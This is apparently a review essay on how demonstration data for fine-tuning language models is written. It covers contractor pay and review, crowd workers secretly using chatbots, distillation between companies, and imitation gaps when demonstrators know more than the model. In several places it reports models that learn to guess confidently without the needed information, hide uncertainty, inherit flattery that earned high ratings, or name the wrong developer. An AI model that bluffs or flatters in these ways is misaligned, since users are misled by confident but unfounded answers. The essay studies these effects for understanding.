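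Ouyang and colleagues found less dependence on individuals in rankings. They split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of preferences from the groups they had trained on and 69.6 percent from the group left out. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test couldn't reveal a habit they shared.

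### What the instructions ask for

Workers can pick up shared habits from their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks for language understanding. The sample questions in the instructions often followed a recognizable pattern, and workers reproduced it, so it was overrepresented in the data. Models trained on such data struggled with examples that didn't follow the pattern. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, cites this work in warning that unclear instructions to labelers can introduce a systematic bias into a model. The warning is plausible, but the measurements behind it come from question-writing tasks.

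OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for InstructGPT's training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. It also told contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, whereas its evaluation guide listed asking for clarification as a helpful response to a confusing instruction. Skipping those prompts would leave fewer clarifying questions in the dataset than following the guide would.

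The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT training prompts, or 89 percent. A person who makes up a question usually has an answer in mind. These choices probably produced few answers that admitted ignorance, although Ouyang and colleagues don't report a count. A model that rarely sees such answers may learn to answer even when it doesn't know.

Instructions can also push writers the other way. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to score hedging higher. They didn't test this suspicion either.

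Recent guidelines address some of these problems. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked guides for the hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The guides define an excellent response as helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and other internal documents show contractors training the chatbot to be less sycophantic. In a recruiting email, Mercor asks for people who can spot confident errors and judge whether an answer is "complete without padding". These instructions are mostly about grading, but a person who also writes answers for the same company is likely to apply them to that work too.

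### What gets past a reviewer

On some Mercor projects that Dzieza describes, a worker spends several hours writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a checklist of what makes it ideal, which other workers then review. How well the review works depends on what the reviewers know and how much time they have. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* discusses a report in which a contractor who rated the output of Google's AI products described a limit of 10 minutes per task.

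Suppose a writer doesn't know an answer but has a 40 percent chance of guessing it. The reviewer isn't a specialist, accepts every correct answer and notices only 30 percent of the wrong ones. The guess passes 82 percent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7). With a specialist who notices 90 percent of wrong answers, it passes 46 percent of the time. The writer does better by admitting ignorance only if reviewers accept the admission more often than the guess. On this reasoning, weak review should produce a dataset of plausible answers, some of them false, but none of the reporting on data companies gives error rates by type of reviewer.

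*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) shows how coarse an acceptance rule can be. The researchers recruited online workers to write answers to 1,000 instructions. Each worker answered 15 questions plus three screening questions. An answer about the number of R's in "strawberry" had to contain the number 3. A recipe had to mention the listed ingredients and include at least two steps. Such rules catch careless workers with little effort, but they also reject anyone who admits not knowing, and they don't distinguish a bare number from a good explanation. The study simulated unreliable supervision with time-limited people and small language models. Under these conditions, SFT kept some of its benefit, but adding preference training with DPO brought no further improvement.

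InstructGPT's demonstrations were often short, which doesn't fit the common guess that acceptance rules also make answers longer because length looks like effort. Half the answers to contractors' prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and half the answers to customers' prompts were 39 tokens or shorter. The task may explain this better than any incentive, since many of the contractors' prompts asked for short outputs such as a label. OpenAI's evaluation guide also counted rambling as a fault. Guidelines that reward thoroughness could instead push writers toward longer answers.

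The labelers' taste also influenced InstructGPT's SFT stage through how long OpenAI trained the models and which one it chose. The models began to overfit after one pass over the data, as measured by log loss on held-out demonstrations. OpenAI still trained for 16 passes because more training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. It also chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so the result did not purely imitate the demonstrations.

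### Volunteers, employees and experts

Other projects gave their writers different reasons to write. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote both the users' and the assistant's parts and rated one another's work. The volunteers had no income to lose and could skip questions without penalty, so they had one less reason to bluff. But they still had reason to seek one another's approval, and unpaid writers choose subjects they enjoy. In the same year, Databricks, a software company, asked its employees to write the 15,000 examples in its Dolly dataset. It ran a contest with an award for the top 20 contributors, which gave them a reason to write quickly.

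*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), from a Polish language-model project, describes conditions closer to an ordinary job. More than 50 annotators had employment contracts. All had university degrees, mostly in linguistics or other humanities, and the senior annotators had doctorates. They spent four weeks learning the guidelines and met every week to discuss difficult cases. Such writers have less reason to rush or to guess what an anonymous reviewer wants. Their regular discussions should make their answers more consistent, but could also spread a shared habit through the whole dataset. These projects differ in language, subject and writers as well as in pay, so comparing the resulting models wouldn't isolate the effect of incentives.

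Paying experts to write answers reduces false ones, because experts need to guess less often. But it can widen the gap between what the writer knows and what the model knows. Dzieza reports that some AI developers want only prompts their models can't yet handle, which workers call "stumpers". A worker who writes a stumper and its ideal answer is therefore paid for an answer that probably requires knowledge or skill the model lacks.

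### How much can a demonstrator change?

All of this would matter less if demonstrations mainly set a model's style, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and the rest written by hand. On 300 prompts, people judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people.

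In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model with its chat version token by token. They gave the base model text that the chat version had written and checked which token it ranked most likely at each position. For one version of Llama 2, the base model's top-ranked token matched the chat model's token 77.7 percent of the time. Many of the differences were stylistic, such as opening phrases and safety disclaimers. The chat model had gone through RL as well as SFT, so even this small difference isn't all due to demonstrations.

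Neither result makes the writers' incentives harmless. Confidence, length and the willingness to say "I don't know" are all matters of style in this sense, and pay and review seem most likely to affect these traits. *LIMA* shows that a small, carefully made dataset can be enough, but not that a carelessly made one does no damage. In its experiment with a smaller model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, filtering the answers for quality raised the average rating from 3.33 to 3.83 out of 6.

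A model that learns its style from so few examples may also be sensitive to the habits of a few people. When the researchers added 30 conversations to the 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues rose from 45 to 76 percent. Ten contractors could write 30 conversations in a day, but a developer could pay them to take a week, which would cost little compared with the rest of training.

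## How much demonstration data is written by AI, and what does the model copy from it?

A developer who gives ten contractors a week to write 30 conversations may still receive text written by a chatbot. One Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed turned to chatbots when the time target for each task kept falling. If a writer submits such text as their own, the developer trains its model to imitate another model instead of the human judgment it paid for.

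### Crowd workers who use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated how often workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used AI to write their answers half a year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. To identify AI text, they trained a classifier on two sets of summaries of the same papers, one written by people for a study published in 2019 and the other generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was right 99 percent of the time on summaries it hadn't seen.

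The detector rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 percent) as more likely AI-written than human-written, and 15 (33 percent) as at least 98 percent likely to be AI-written. The range of 33 to 46 percent therefore reflects the choice of threshold. The small sample adds more uncertainty than that choice does, since the confidence intervals for the two estimates together stretch from 20 to 61 percent.

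Keystroke records support the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Among pasted summaries that shared very little wording with the original abstract, it labeled 10 of 13 as AI-written. Still, nobody knows for certain who wrote any of the 46 summaries. The task was also unusually easy to hand to ChatGPT, because workers could paste in the instructions unchanged.

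A month later, the group repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and again estimated that about a third used a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) report this in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, where they also tested ways to prevent it. Among another 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6 percent when the researchers took no precautions. It fell to about 16 percent when they told workers not to use a chatbot and made copying difficult, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The researchers found strong evidence, such as stray text from ChatGPT's interface, that 31 workers had used a chatbot, but only 11 of them admitted it.

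Later estimates vary much more. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 percent of the Prolific users surveyed, about 800 people according to Stanford's business school, said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people $1.25 in the summer of 2025 to take a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. When they asked another 50 Prolific users not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had.

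The Mechanical Turk figure may overstate how many separate people were involved, because 41 percent of the respondents had closely related internet addresses. A few operators could have run many of the accounts. But the platform seems to matter more than the year.

A study that Prolific funded produced a much lower estimate. It flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The study looked for software that completes a survey by itself, so its results are weak evidence of how many people paste in a chatbot's answer. Outside researchers also can't check Prolific's detection tool.

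Some AI-written text stays in datasets labeled as human-written. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for free-text answers, including 38 who collected them to train models. Forty-four researchers had noticed AI-written answers. More than half of the 44 removed those answers, but six kept them without special treatment.

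None of these studies covers the contractors who work for chatbot developers. Those contractors usually earn more and have to pass a screening. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. One said that people lose the work "all the time" for using AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid this and that it removes anyone it catches. So some contractors use AI, but nobody has published a rate, and many contractors grade answers instead of writing them.

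### Why it pays, and why quality checks don't stop it

A Mechanical Turk worker who spends four minutes writing a $1 summary earns $15 an hour. If pasting one from a chatbot takes one minute, the worker earns $60 an hour when the buyer accepts everything and $30 when the buyer rejects half. Honest work pays better only if the buyer rejects more than three quarters of the pasted summaries.

Few buyers could do that. In the 2023 study, the commercial detector GPTZero identified six of ten ChatGPT summaries. OpenAI's reviewers are told not to use such tools because they are unreliable, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. They look instead for repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work, and are told not to explain their suspicions, since that would help writers hide their use of AI.

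A contractor paid by the hour gains less from each pasted answer than one paid per task, and can lose the whole job if caught. Losing the job is the main penalty for using AI, but it is a weaker deterrent for someone whose project may end next week than for someone who expects months of steady work.

Saving time may not be the only motive. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took longer than the others, a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. These users may have wanted to save effort, or worked on several tasks at once.

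Reviewing answers only for quality can increase the share that comes from another model. In the Prolific experiments, the summaries that the classifier labeled as AI-written kept 40 percent of the important keywords from the abstract, while the human ones kept 31 percent. If AI writes 30 percent of submitted answers, and reviewers accept 90 percent of those and 70 percent of the human ones, the AI share of accepted answers rises to 36 percent.

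### What a mislabeled dataset passes on

A model minimizes log loss by matching the mixture of answers from everyone who wrote its data, including any chatbot. Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Requests for deletion appeared in 29.6 percent of the human answers and 11.1 percent of the suspected AI answers. If AI wrote a third of a training set, a model that matched the mixture would produce such requests 23 percent of the time. Developers who wanted to teach it what people think would get a model whose answers fall between those of people and those of a chatbot.

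Respondents to the same survey also said whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those sixteen chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other respondents named a scientist, and many chose a friend or relative.

AI text is repetitive, so it influences the model more than its share of the data suggests. Suppose a third of the answers come from a chatbot that always begins with "Certainly", and the human writers divide evenly among 20 other openings. A model that matches the data begins with "Certainly" a third of the time. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it does so 83 percent of the time. Lower temperatures favor the most common opening, and each human opening has a share of only about 3 percent, so much of the human writers' variety is lost.

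A model trained on a chatbot's answers can copy tendencies that the chatbot learned through RL, such as flattery that earned high ratings, even if the new model's developer never trained on ratings. When a contractor on an OpenAI project pastes answers from ChatGPT, those answers may also become training data for ChatGPT's successor, which breaks one of the conditions for the no-incentive result. If the two models share a base model, subliminal learning could pass on traits that no reviewer would find in the text.

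### Imitating a stronger model openly

Developers are open about most AI-written demonstrations. For example, other models wrote most of the SFT answers for Olmo 3, and the Allen Institute documented which models. This practice of training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" is called distillation.

Early results suggested that a model fine-tuned on another model's answers mainly learns to copy its style. In 2023, many groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested this with base models of up to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the fine-tuned models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the imitation data didn't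 cover well. The models had improved in style, persona and following instructions, but not in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving.

The raters evidently mistook confident, well-organized answers for correct ones, and this confident, organized manner was what the model inherited most easily. According to the paper, a developer whose base model is as good as a competitor's can easily copy the competing model's persona and behavior without paying for expensive annotation.

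Later distillation has transferred reasoning ability as well as style. The DeepSeek-R1 team fine-tuned smaller models on the 800,000 examples from R1's own SFT stage, most of which were filtered reasoning examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students. When the team trained the same base model by large-scale RL instead of imitation, it solved 47.0 percent.

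The two results are compatible. R1's examples include the steps of a solution, so the student can learn a procedure, and it was tested on the same kind of problem it trained on. The 2023 imitators learned from ordinary chat answers, which give a conclusion but often leave out how the teacher reached it. The Qwen base model was also much better at mathematics before imitation began. These differences don't make it easier for a student to copy facts it lacks. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg warned in 2023 that training on another model's answers could teach a model to make things up.

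### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name the wrong company as their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models through their public interfaces and found that 11 of them (27 percent) did this at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek, four named Anthropic, and two named another developer, including Baidu's ERNIE, which named "OpenCore AI". These counts overlap because some models gave different answers in different conversations. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts to test whether models keep to their own identity, found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

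*Just Ask* interprets the pattern as a sign that text from the leading labs dominates fine-tuning data. This is plausible, since a model fine-tuned on text containing "I was made by OpenAI" lowers its loss by reproducing that sentence. But the web has contained many chatbot conversations since 2022, so a model could also learn the sentence in pre-training, without distillation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists cases that distillation explains poorly. GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, and Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese.

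A model may also give a name that isn't its teacher's. *Just Ask* lists Allen Institute models among those that identify as OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not among those that identify as DeepSeek models, although DeepSeek R1 wrote much of the SFT text for Olmo 3 Think. A correct name isn't evidence against distillation either. A developer can fix the name with a few examples, as Reflection did when it wrote some of Beam's identity data by hand, without changing anything else the model copied.

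### How much distillation explains

In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

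Billions of tokens would be a tiny part of pre-training, which uses trillions, but they could fill an entire SFT dataset. If the 2.27 million examples for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 2.3 billion. The companies may not have used all of the text for SFT, since the advisory also mentions RL.

Some details in the advisory don't fit its timeline. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so they could have contributed only to later versions, not to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

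Documents from China show that the practice is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. They cautioned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller models on them.

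Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry had already said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models. Olmo 3 is an open American example of this practice.

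To settle this, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in whether they trained on the American answers, rather than count tokens. No one has published such a comparison at this scale, and the smaller ones have conflicting results. Distillation clearly beat RL for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but an Olmo 3 model that had finished SFT got worse with further imitation of a stronger model.

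The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, to make copying less effective. A company that did this would be a demonstrator with an incentive to make its answers less useful for training another model. A developer who couldn't tell which answers the company had altered would train on those too.

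## What does an imitator learn when the demonstrator knows or can do more?

A demonstrator who wants only to help can still teach a model to mislead people if the demonstrator uses information the model never receives or a skill it lacks. The log loss trains the model to give the same answers without the information or skill that made them reasonable.

### Guessing what the demonstrator saw

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model on its support staff's replies to one common message, "The app won't sync. What should I do?" Seventy percent of the customers who send it use Android phones and 30 percent use iPhones. The staff can see each customer's account, which lists the phone in 95 percent of cases, and they send the steps for that phone. In the other 5 percent, they ask which phone the customer has. The training data contain the messages and replies, but not the accounts.

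Let x be the message, h what the screen showed, and y the reply. The share of replies that are y is

q(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, h) P(h | x)

where the sum runs over everything the screen might have shown. The log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal q. Here that means sending the Android steps 66.5 percent of the time and the iPhone steps 28.5 percent of the time, and asking about the phone 5 percent of the time.

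You would get the same distribution of replies by picking an account record at random with probability P(h | x) and then answering as the staff would after reading it. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore behaves as if it had made up a record and then answered as though the record were real. The equation describes only the model's output, so the network doesn't have to work this way internally.

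The staff never send the wrong steps, but the model sends them to 40 percent of customers (0.665 × 0.3 + 0.285 × 0.7). It is never told which phone a customer has, yet it asks only 5 percent of the time, because that is how often the staff didn't know. At a sampling temperature near zero, it would send everyone the Android steps without asking.

The problem is hard to notice because a wrong reply looks just like a right one. The company could add the phone to the prompt, but the staff may also have known about an outage that morning or remembered the customer from last week. The model will guess at anything the company leaves out, without indicating that it is guessing.

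Something similar happens with models that write radiology reports. Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, which a model trained on single images never sees. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0 percent of a model's reports referred to earlier exams it had no access to. Retraining the model without such sentences reduced these references by 99.8 percent but also lowered a score for clinical accuracy by 4.0 percent. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe models that write "new from prior exam" without having received an earlier exam. The researchers instead supplied the missing context, including earlier exams and the reason for the scan, which improved the reports and reduced unfounded comparisons by 12.2 percent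 in the findings and 18.0 percent in the summary.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of the equation for agents that imitate a better-informed teacher. The student learns the teacher's policy averaged over everything the student can't observe. They call the resulting difference between student and teacher the imitation gap.

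One of their examples has several doors. With four doors, the first opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three, picked at random each time, gives 2, and the remaining two give −2 each. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student can't tell these three doors apart, so it learns to open one of them at random, for an average reward of −0.67. It would do better to work out the code, but the teacher never opens the first door, so the student never sees the code used. RL after imitation would have to undo this habit and find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

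RL is more likely to work in the support example, because a clarifying question is much easier to find than a long code. If the reward is 1 for giving the right steps and 0.9 for asking first, asking beats the best guess, which averages 0.7. But RL can reinforce asking only if the model already asks occasionally.

### When the model knows more, or calculates worse

The equation also applies when the model knows more than its demonstrators. Pharmacy assistants might look up the dose in 60 percent of their conversations and rely on memory in the rest, getting 5 percent of those remembered doses wrong. A model trained on these conversations may already know every dose from pre-training, but its loss is still lowest when it looks up the dose in 60 percent of conversations and gives a wrong dose in 2 percent (5 percent of the remaining 40 percent).

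Needless lookups are usually less dangerous than unfounded guesses, but they waste time and may lead a developer to underestimate the model's knowledge. The same model can guess on subjects where its demonstrators were experts and look things up needlessly on subjects where they were beginners.

A demonstrator and a model can also have the same information but differ in how well they reason from it. Suppose the demonstrators multiply two-digit numbers correctly in their heads and use a calculator for longer ones. The model learns to use the calculator only where they did. If it gets 80 percent of two-digit products right on its own, it will get the rest wrong even though a calculator is available. A model that could reliably multiply five-digit numbers on its own would still use the calculator for them.

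The product of two numbers in the prompt follows from the prompt, so it isn't hidden information in the usual sense. But a model that can't work out the product has to guess, just as it would if one of the numbers were missing. The loss on the product's digits pushes the model to multiply better, but the loss on the decision to use a calculator only pushes it to match what the demonstrators did, however well or badly it multiplies.

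### Behavior the model can't match

The support example assumes that the model can match its demonstrators' distribution of replies. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes a robot that can't match a person stacking blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the rest of the time. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person, so by many measures of similarity its best imitation is to fail every time.

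The log loss leads to much the same result. Let f be the probability that the robot stacks the blocks quickly and c the probability that the pile collapses. The expected loss is

− 0.95 log f − 0.05 log c

The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so the formula has no term for a slow success, and the robot can't lower its loss by making one more likely. Suppose the robot succeeds in one of every hundred hurried attempts. Its loss is still lowest when it always hurries, so it fails 99 percent of the time, even if it could succeed every time by going slowly.

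The developer wants a slow success, but the person never demonstrates one. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will do only what its user would do, and that such a guarantee wouldn't be desirable. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators of humans are probably safe depends on the imitation being good, so it is weaker for a system that can't match its demonstrators.

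Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximization, for example by training the robot on a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behavior. He notes, however, that maximization has its own problems. A developer could also record the demonstrations while the person operates the robot by remote control, so that the demonstrations include only what the robot can do.

### Treating a guess as evidence

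Once the support model has written "On your Android phone", those words are part of its context, and it goes on to give the Android steps. In the training data, only staff who had seen the account wrote those words, so they were reliable evidence that the customer had an Android phone. They provide no evidence about the customer's phone when the model writes them after a guess.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is:

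P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

A model trained on records of the expert then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It opens each box half the time, which matches the records. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, the same formula gives a probability of 1. It then predicts a prize whichever box it opens, but finds the frog half the time.

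The model's choice was random, so it should leave the probability unchanged. In causal terms, the choice is an intervention, an action that comes from outside the process that produced the data. Ortega and colleagues write it with the symbol "do":

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½

They call the first calculation a self-delusion. Their simulation of five slot machines shows that it can persist even when the model gets feedback. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the model treats its own choices as evidence, each time it plays a machine it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so they still double when the model plays a machine and loses.

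In two of three 20-round runs, such a model mostly played a wrong machine, and in one of those it won only 5 times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

Chat formats mark which words belong to the assistant, but this doesn't solve the problem. In SFT data, the marked words were written by a demonstrator who had the relevant information. If a customer replies that there is no such menu, the support model may well tell them to look again, because its training data has no examples of staff who had the wrong phone in mind.

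Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model makes its own choice, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the expert's choice, but the episode continues from the model's choice. This teaches the model not to treat its own earlier choices as evidence about the hidden facts.

The method needs an expert who can respond during training. Ordinary SFT uses recorded demonstrations, which don't show what would have happened after a different choice, and adding more recordings of the same kind doesn't fix this. The effect is small when the rest of the conversation reveals what the demonstrator knew. Ortega and colleagues support their argument with calculations, the simulation and an invented conversation with a fast-food chatbot, which don't show how common self-delusion is in real chat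 models.

### When hidden information does no harm

Some information hidden from the imitator makes no difference. An employee may open with "Hi" or "Hello" depending on their mood, but a model that has no information about their mood loses nothing by picking one at random.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when an imitator can match its demonstrator's results without seeing the reward. If the imitator observes everything that directly affected the demonstrator's action, behavior cloning is enough. Otherwise, the causal diagram guarantees success if and only if the imitator observes some set of variables Z, possibly empty, such that the action and the reward are independent given Z in the diagram with all arrows out of the action removed.

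Without those arrows, the action has no effect on the reward, so any remaining connection between them comes from a common cause. The test fails when Z doesn't account for something hidden that affects both the demonstrator's choice and how well that choice works. The customer's phone affects both, because it determines which steps the staff send and which steps work, while the staff member's mood affects only the greeting.

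In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone can't see the tail light. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1. A policy that perfectly matches the driver's behavior, given what the drone can see, earns 0.5 on average. If the tail light affected the driver's choices but had no direct effect on the reward, the same policy would do as well as the driver.

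When the test fails, imitation may still work for particular probabilities, and the paper gives a method for finding some of these cases. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to sequences of decisions, and an answer written token by token is one such sequence.

Hidden information is also harmless if the imitator can work it out from what it sees. Robert and Qader (2026) apply this rule from robotics to language models in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They cite a driving system whose teacher saw the exact layout of the road, while the student had only a camera. The student learned to drive because it could recover the layout from the images. In the support example, a customer's mention of an Apple charger almost certainly reveals which phone they have, so the average reply over possible accounts is close to the right one.

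### Answers written with the solution in view

Developers sometimes deliberately give the demonstrator information that the imitator won't have. They show a model the solution to a problem, have it write an answer, and train it to give such answers without seeing the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution changes the answers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 math problems that it could sometimes solve, and measured doubt by counting how often ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" appeared.

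| What the model saw besides the problem | Average score | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then used ordinary SFT to train two copies of the model, each on 800 correct answers. The model had written one copy's answers unaided and the other's with the full solution in view. The original model scored 54.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0 percent, and the copy trained on solution-guided answers scored 20.2 percent. On an easier benchmark, where the original scored 92.2 percent, the two copies scored 90.9 and 65.5 percent, respectively.

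Every training answer was correct, so false demonstrations can't explain the drop. As with the blocks, the demonstrator used a quick method that the imitator couldn't carry out. The model with the solution could go straight to the result. The model without it needed a long search with second thoughts and corrections, but SFT taught it to skip that search.

The guided answers were both shorter and more confident, so this comparison doesn't show which change caused the harm. Kim and colleagues also ran RL with a penalty for using the ten words of doubt. Accuracy fell, though by less than in their RL experiments with a teacher that had seen the solution. This is evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm, but the penalty also shortened the answers.

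Many recent methods don't train on recorded answers. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer, and a teacher, which is a copy of the model given the solution, computes probabilities for each token in that answer. The student is trained to move its own probabilities toward the teacher's. It therefore trains on its own text, but the teacher still has information that the student lacks.

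*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of showing the teacher a solution that the student can't see. The student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, averaged 37.2 percent on three sets of competition problems before training. After training, it averaged 39.2 percent with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, 35.0 percent when that teacher also saw the solution, and 30.8 percent when the teacher was a copy of the student that saw the solution.

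When the student reconsidered a step, the teacher without the solution tended to support words such as "wait", while the teacher with the solution discouraged them. After training, the students hedged, checked and backtracked less, even relative to answer length. A model that could see the solution wrote shorter answers and remained accurate. Its students also learned to write shorter answers, but became less accurate when they had room to reason at length.

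In an extreme case, a student gains nothing by imitating a teacher that always succeeds. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task where the student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's string and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always succeed on its own. But the student can't see the last bit in advance, and it is independent of all the earlier ones. Averaged over the last bit's two possible values, the teacher's prediction at each position is 50 percent for either bit, which is what the student was doing already. With ten bits, the student succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, both before and after training.

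A teacher that knows the answer can also affect a student's stated confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with such a teacher on science questions. Its average stated confidence rose from 90 to 97 percent, while its accuracy rose from 31 to 49 percent. The gap between the two narrowed from 59 to 48 points, although the paper describes the result as worsening overconfidence. The evidence of harm is clearer in a test of software tool use, where stated confidence averaged 99.6 percent after training. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40 to 9 percent. When the researchers replaced the teacher's confidence in the training targets with the student's own success rate, confidence averaged 70 percent and accuracy 71 percent.

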